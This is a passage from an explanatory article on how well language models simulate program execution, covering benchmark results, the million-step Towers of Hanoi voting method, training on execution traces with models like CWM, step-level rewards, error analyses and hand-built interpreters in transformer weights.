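| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

An interpreter would score 100 percent in every column, so models still fall short when they can write out their reasoning, and by more on the longer runs. When these four models were given the longer input for the same Python programs, 339 answers went from correct to wrong and 26 went from wrong to correct.

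The researchers warn that these gaps do not measure the effect of length alone. A longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The questions about variables also differ because they use a modified copy of the program and ask for several values at once in a fixed format.

Other results from the benchmark fit poorly with a constant chance of error per step. In the case with 1,002 passes through the loop, the point inside the loop comes after 501 passes. If other cases are similar and the models worked through the loop pass by pass, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 63.5 percent after the loop would imply about 80 percent at the halfway point, but it scored 65.5 percent there. The other three models also scored much lower inside the loop than a constant error rate would predict from their scores after it.

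One possible reason is that the models understand only some of the programs and fail on the rest however short the run is. They may also find shortcuts to the final values. The long input in the same case is "01" repeated 501 times, so a model that noticed the pattern could work out a formula for the result.

A statistical analysis of the Python programs gives a similar result. After accounting for the model, the type of question and the size of the program's state, the analysis found that doubling the length of the run was associated with 5 percent higher odds of a wrong answer. The 95 percent interval ran from 1 percent lower to 11 percent higher, so the data are compatible with no effect. Length itself may explain less of the gap than the table suggests. The benchmark doesn't record how many tokens the models used or whether any answers were cut off, so running out of tokens could have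 caused some of the errors.

### A million steps without an error

If long calculations fail mainly because of occasional slips, repeating each step should fix them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks when they wrote the whole list of moves in one go.

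Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. For each move, they made a separate call to the model, gave it the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. For answers of normal length, the rate was on the order of one in a thousand, which would still produce about a thousand errors over the full task.

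To remove these, they asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a single attempt is right with probability *p* and all wrong attempts give the same wrong answer, the chance that the correct move wins by *k* votes is

```
1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

With *p* at 99.9 percent and a lead of three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a billion steps. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99.9 percent. With a lead of two votes, it would be about 35 percent.

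The system solved the puzzle without error. The formula assumes that repeated attempts fail independently, which was nearly true, but a few positions confused the model repeatedly, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by throwing away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was wrong much more often when it answered such a simple question at length.

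Voting made only a small difference when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running total with Gemma 3 12B. It can help only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. Their model's context also included its whole history, with its past mistakes, whereas Meyerson and colleagues gave theirs only the current position. Removing older turns from the context helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment too.

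The million-step result shows that errors don't have to pile up over a long task when a language model performs each step. It doesn't establish that a model can execute a long program alone, because ordinary software stored the position, passed it to the next call, counted the votes and discarded suspect answers. The model never had to keep track of more than one step. The method also needed at least three million model calls to produce a list of moves that a few lines of Python could generate in about a second.

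## Whether training closes the gap

A model may simulate its own programs badly because it lacks practice, since its training text probably contains few execution traces. If practice shrinks the accuracy drop without any change to the network's design, then part of the drop came from a missing skill, and the last premise of the argument for a limit is false for that part.

The experiments on Codex and its successors support the claim that a model fails without special training. One good example is enough to show that a model can succeed after training. A list of failures cannot prove the much stronger claim that no training could make a network of this design succeed, because each failure rules out only the training that somebody tried.

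### Millions of recorded runs

Nye and colleagues' scratchpad training had already helped, but it used few traces by today's standards. Meta's researchers used many more to train CWM, a model with 32 billion parameters. *CWM* reports that they collected Python functions from online sources, generated inputs automatically, and recorded traces of more than 120 million functions.

Each training example starts with the source code and a marker for the point where the run begins. After that, it alternates between the current values of the variables and the line about to run. An ellipsis stands for any value that hasn't changed. In the pen problem, the example would show 25,273 for `left` and an ellipsis for `pens` after the second line. The model therefore has to learn which line runs next and what that line does to the variables.

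The researchers added execution traces of contest solutions and of software projects' tests, and had another model rewrite about 75 million traces as explanations in ordinary language. Execution traces and records of software agents at work made up 30 percent of a 5-trillion-token training stage.

CWM differs from other models in too many ways for its scores to isolate the effect of the traces. Meta therefore trained several 8-billion-parameter models on the same first 6 trillion tokens, varying only the next trillion. The last column shows results on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real faults in software projects. The models received some further tuning before that test.

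| Data added, percent correct | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| Code changes, traces and agent records | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Adding traces raised output prediction accuracy from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. It helped much less with finding an input that produces a given output, and it did not improve software repair.

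Maimon and colleagues got similar gains by training on execution traces rewritten as explanations. On CRUXEval's output task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 37.5 to 68.0 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter one from 48.5 to 75.5 percent. A score of 45 percent from a model trained without this data evidently understated what a network of that size could learn to do.

### Answering at once after all that practice

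CWM can predict a function's output immediately, write a full trace first, or reason freely in words. Meta compared these three methods on CRUXEval, using the final model and a version from before reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. In that stage, the model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.

| Percent correct | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
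|---|---|---|
| Output at once, ordinary prompt | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Output at once, trace format | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Full trace | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning in words | 83.3 | 94.3 |

Even this model, which was trained on traces, lost about 20 points or more when it had to answer directly instead of writing a trace, so it still needed to write out the steps.

CWM ultimately scored higher with free reasoning than with full traces, but free reasoning used 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for a full trace. Unexpectedly, its lead came from reinforcement learning on contest programming, software repair and mathematics, which raised free-reasoning scores by 11 points but did not improve scores with full traces. Before that stage, CWM had done better with traces. Text-davinci-003 had shown the opposite pattern on GSM8K, doing much worse with traces than with prose. Although the tests differ,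 the contrast is consistent with the suspicion that the older model had seldom seen a trace.

### Rewards for the right output

Maimon and colleagues' study is the closest to the original question, because its models simulate programs that they themselves generated. In the first of two training stages, the models learned from the explanations, about 80 million for ordinary functions and 115,000 for contest solutions. The researchers threw out any explanation that ended in the wrong output, but those they kept could still contain mistakes in the middle. One of their printed examples reaches the right result even though it describes a running value as growing by 1 at each step when the value stays at 1.

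The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 143,000 combinations of a program, an input and the true output. The model could reason up to the limit of its context, then received +1 for the right output and −1 for a wrong one. In a version of CWM trained only to predict outputs, this stage raised accuracy on solutions to contest problems from 30.3 to 89.6 percent for one set of problems and from 38.4 to 89.2 percent for another.

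The version of CWM trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs was wrong about its own programs less than half as often as the official CWM. When the official model had five attempts at each prediction, at least one was right in 80.4 and 87.9 percent of cases, about what the new version achieved in one attempt. Much of the improvement was therefore in reliability. But such training must do more than that, because the version without reinforcement learning got only 62.1 and 73.5 percent even with ten attempts, well short of what the new version achieved in one.

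The error rates also allow a rough estimate of the effect on the accuracy drop. Suppose 60 percent of a model's programs are correct, it never gets the right answer from a wrong program, and it mispredicts correct programs as often as programs in general. Simulating its programs instead of running them would then lower its accuracy by about 25 points at the official CWM's error rate on the harder set (42.3 percent), and by about 12 points at the new version's rate (19.8 percent).

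The set-up also removes one of the earlier doubts about faithfulness, because the model simulates the program without seeing the problem statement or the expected output. It receives only the program and the input. In one example, the task is to decide whether pressing Backspace in place of some letters can turn one string into another. The model's program does not account for Backspace doing nothing when the text is empty. A correct program would print YES, NO, NO, YES for the test input, but the model correctly predicted that its faulty program would print NO four times.

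A single example chosen by the researchers can't show how often this happens. Their training data for prediction included only correct solutions, so a model could have earned some of its reward by working out what the program was meant to do. The test programs also included wrong solutions, and a separate score for those would show whether the model had learned to do this.

### Rewards for the steps in between

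If a model is rewarded only for the final output, it earns the same reward for a lucky guess as for tracing the program correctly. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by also checking intermediate values. Another language model inserts print statements into a program after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns. Python runs the program to get the true values. The model being trained must then reason before predicting each printed value, and finally predict the output.

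Training compares several attempts at the same program and favors those that get a given value right when others get it wrong. A right value also earns a bonus that depends on what follows:

```
bonus = 1 + share of later printed values that are right
```

The method gives no bonus for a wrong value. The bonus has a weight of 0.3, so the comparison between attempts remains the main signal. The method favors a correct value that leads to further correct values over a correct value that the model then fails to use.

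The resulting model has 7 billion parameters and scored 91.6 percent on CRUXEval's output task, just above GPT-4o's 90.5. The more informative comparison is with a version that received rewards for final answers only:

| Percent correct, CRUXEval output task | Printed values | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.2 | 75.2 |
| Rewards for final answers only | 66.3 | 84.5 |
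| Rewards for each step | 80.7 | 91.6 |

Rewarding the steps improved the intermediate values by 14 points and the final output by 7. The 7-point gain is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 88.0 percent for the middle row, which would make the gain less than 4 points. The first two models often reached the right output after a wrong intermediate value, and the third still sometimes did.

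Wang and colleagues also removed the print statements and had the model predict the answer without writing the intermediate values. Its average over CRUXEval's two tasks fell from 91.1 to 84.8 percent, slightly below the 86.0 percent of CodeReasoner, an earlier model of the same size trained without step rewards. They conclude that their model had internalized execution as a general ability. It kept most of its accuracy without the printed values but lost its advantage over CodeReasoner. Part of that advantage may also come from changes to the test programs, since the model that inserted the print statements could split a complicated line into several simpler ones.

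### Simulated runs in place of real ones

Predicting outputs is useful in practice if the predictions are good enough to replace an interpreter. Maimon and colleagues had a model write several solutions to a contest problem, simulate each one on the sample tests in the problem statement, and submit the one it predicted would pass the most tests. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points according to their introduction, though their results section gives a range of 2 to 8 points. Submissions improved even though the model had already seen those tests while writing its solutions.

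In another experiment the model could revise its program after simulating it, up to nine times. The researchers compared this with real execution:

| Percent of problems solved, one submission | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CWM trained to solve problems, no feedback | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Feedback from simulated runs | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Feedback from real runs | 65.3 | 63.8 |

Maimon and colleagues call the remaining 1.5 to 2.1 point gap to real execution relatively small, but real feedback added only 4.5 and 2.8 points on the two sets. Simulated feedback gave about half of that benefit on each.

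Without the special training, the same cycle of simulation and revision lowered the share of problems solved. The official CWM dropped 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 points on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3-32B dropped 10.6 and 20.1 points. The researchers read the replies and found that the models predicted outputs poorly and ignored the feedback. After training, the model turned a failing program into a working one in 10.4 percent of cases and broke a working one in 5.0 percent.

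### The errors that practice leaves

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined the errors CWM still makes when it writes full traces. On CRUXEval, CWM predicted 85.0 percent of outputs correctly and 14.2 percent incorrectly, and ran out of tokens on the other 0.8 percent, or about six of the 800 cases. On HumanEval, where the functions are somewhat longer, it was right 91.4 percent of the time. It hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens on 4.1 percent of the traces, which caused almost half of its failures there.

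Strings made up 46 percent of CRUXEval's outputs but 73 percent of the wrong predictions. To find out whether string programs are merely more complicated, Rahmani built programs that apply one simple function to the result of another, up to five deep. With numbers, lists, sets and four other kinds of data, CWM got all 70 programs right at a depth of five. With strings it got 75 percent right at a depth of two and 25 percent at a depth of five. It averaged 95.3 percent accuracy on single string functions, so if its errors were independent, it would have got about 79 percent right at a depth of five.

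Rahmani attributes this to tokenization. The model receives text as tokens rather than separate letters, and the same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbors. For example, "-." is one token on its own, but that token doesn't appear when "a-.-.b" is tokenized, so a model that has to split the string at "-." has no matching token. The explanation is plausible, but a full test would require training the same model with a token for each character. The strings also grow as functions add to them, which could make the later steps harder for other reasons.

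If the explanation is right, these errors come from the system's design, specifically how it splits text. They would still be weak evidence about whether a network can follow a program, since the same model followed equally deep programs perfectly with other data.

Some errors came from lines that performed several steps at once. Rahmani rewrote the failed CRUXEval programs so that intermediate values got their own variables, and sometimes replaced a built-in string function with a loop over characters. This raised the score from 85.0 to 90.4 percent, fixing more than a third of the failures. However, Rahmani rewrote only the failed cases, so the result doesn't show whether rewriting would also make some correct answers wrong.

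Rahmani tested long runs with programs in which every line rearranges the values of five variables. CWM writes out the state after each line, so it doesn't have to track the rearrangements within its layers, but its accuracy still collapsed beyond 64 lines. It usually failed because it copied the next line of the program incorrectly and then applied the wrong rearrangement. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM was still 90 percent accurate after 128 lines, or roughly one error in 1,200 steps.

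So the model was very good at updating variables and worse at keeping its place in the program. The 90 percent result is for a model that was given the next line, and finding that line is part of an interpreter's job. But further training seems more likely to fix losing one's place in a long list than an inability to execute instructions.

### Skill or familiarity

CRUXEval's functions are short, and a language model wrote them in a fairly uniform style. A model trained on 120 million traced functions may have become familiar with such functions without getting much better at following code in general. The flat scores on SWE-bench Verified are consistent with that, although repairing software takes many other skills. Rahmani cites several studies that found mixed benefits from traces. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, training on traces of human-written functions could lower performance.

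CWM's other results give the objection some support. The official model scored 94.3 percent on CRUXEval with free reasoning but only 57.7 and 68.6 percent on its own contest programs. Meta also tested whether it could tell which of 230 small programs would eventually stop, when half of them never do. With long reasoning, CWM and Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size from another company, both scored about 94 percent. With shorter reasoning, CWM scored 55 percent and Qwen 68. Training on traces gave CWM no visible advantage on this question, which a finite trace can't answer directly.

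CWM correctly predicted 94.4 percent of outputs on functions that Meta had set aside from its own collection, so it hadn't simply memorized those functions. The result could still reflect familiarity with their style, and it is higher than the 88.0 percent that CWM scored on CRUXEval in the same test.

Longer programs from other sources are better evidence. Maimon and colleagues trained their model on problems from CodeContests, but it also improved by 18 points on LiveCodeBench, a different collection, compared with 22 points on held-out CodeContests problems. It also correctly predicted 86.1 percent of outputs for programs written by Qwen3-32B, although its training programs came from two other models. Gains that carry over to new problems and to another model's programs are hard to explain by style alone.

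All of these are still single-file Python contest programs. Maimon and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with operations such as multiplying large numbers or taking logarithms. Longer runs remain harder even for much stronger models, as *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* illustrates. The evidence suggests that the skill is real and that training can improve it a great deal over a limited range of programs, but it doesn't establish how far that range can grow.

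### Interpreters built into the weights

A transformer's weights can be set so that it executes programs, so training is not doomed by a lack of suitable weights. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues showed this in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* by setting the weights of a looped transformer by hand. The input holds both the instructions and the memory, and a fixed number of layers emulates a simple computer, including function calls and conditional jumps.

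Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, built an interpreter that works more like a language model writing a trace. It takes the program as ordinary input tokens and writes out the execution as it goes. It can run translated C programs reliably for millions of steps. According to *Loom* (2026), the interpreter has seven layers and hidden states of 36 numbers, whereas CWM has 64 layers and hidden states of 6,144 numbers. The construction in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) instead stores the lines of one program in the weights, so it would need new weights for every program.

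Other projects start from existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) mentions two, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B. A transformer that can write down its steps can therefore execute programs, so any argument that the architecture makes this impossible must be wrong.

But even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculated weights for adding, subtracting and multiplying numbers of up to six digits and put them into two language models, using no training examples. The models then got 99.2 and 100 percent of the problems right. With ordinary fine-tuning on 12,800 examples, the same two models got only 42.2 and 61.7 percent right.

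The comparison is somewhat unequal because Sah widened the networks to fit the new circuits, and the fine-tuning lasted only 400 steps. Longer training might have done much better. Still, the comparison illustrates that a model can fail at a calculation after fine-tuning even though a slightly larger network of nearly the same design can do it perfectly.

*Loom* cites a proof that two-layer networks can learn binary addition, multiplication and a minimal computer instruction exactly. The proof uses an approximation that describes very wide networks, so it doesn't carry over directly to training a model like CWM.

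A proof that no training could succeed would have to cover every setting of the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem on fixed depth does that, given the standard assumption about circuits, but only for long computations by a network that doesn't write out intermediate steps. For networks that do, the constructions suggest that suitable weights exist. CWM still makes errors with strings and long programs, but these are failures of one trained model and don't rule out success with different training.
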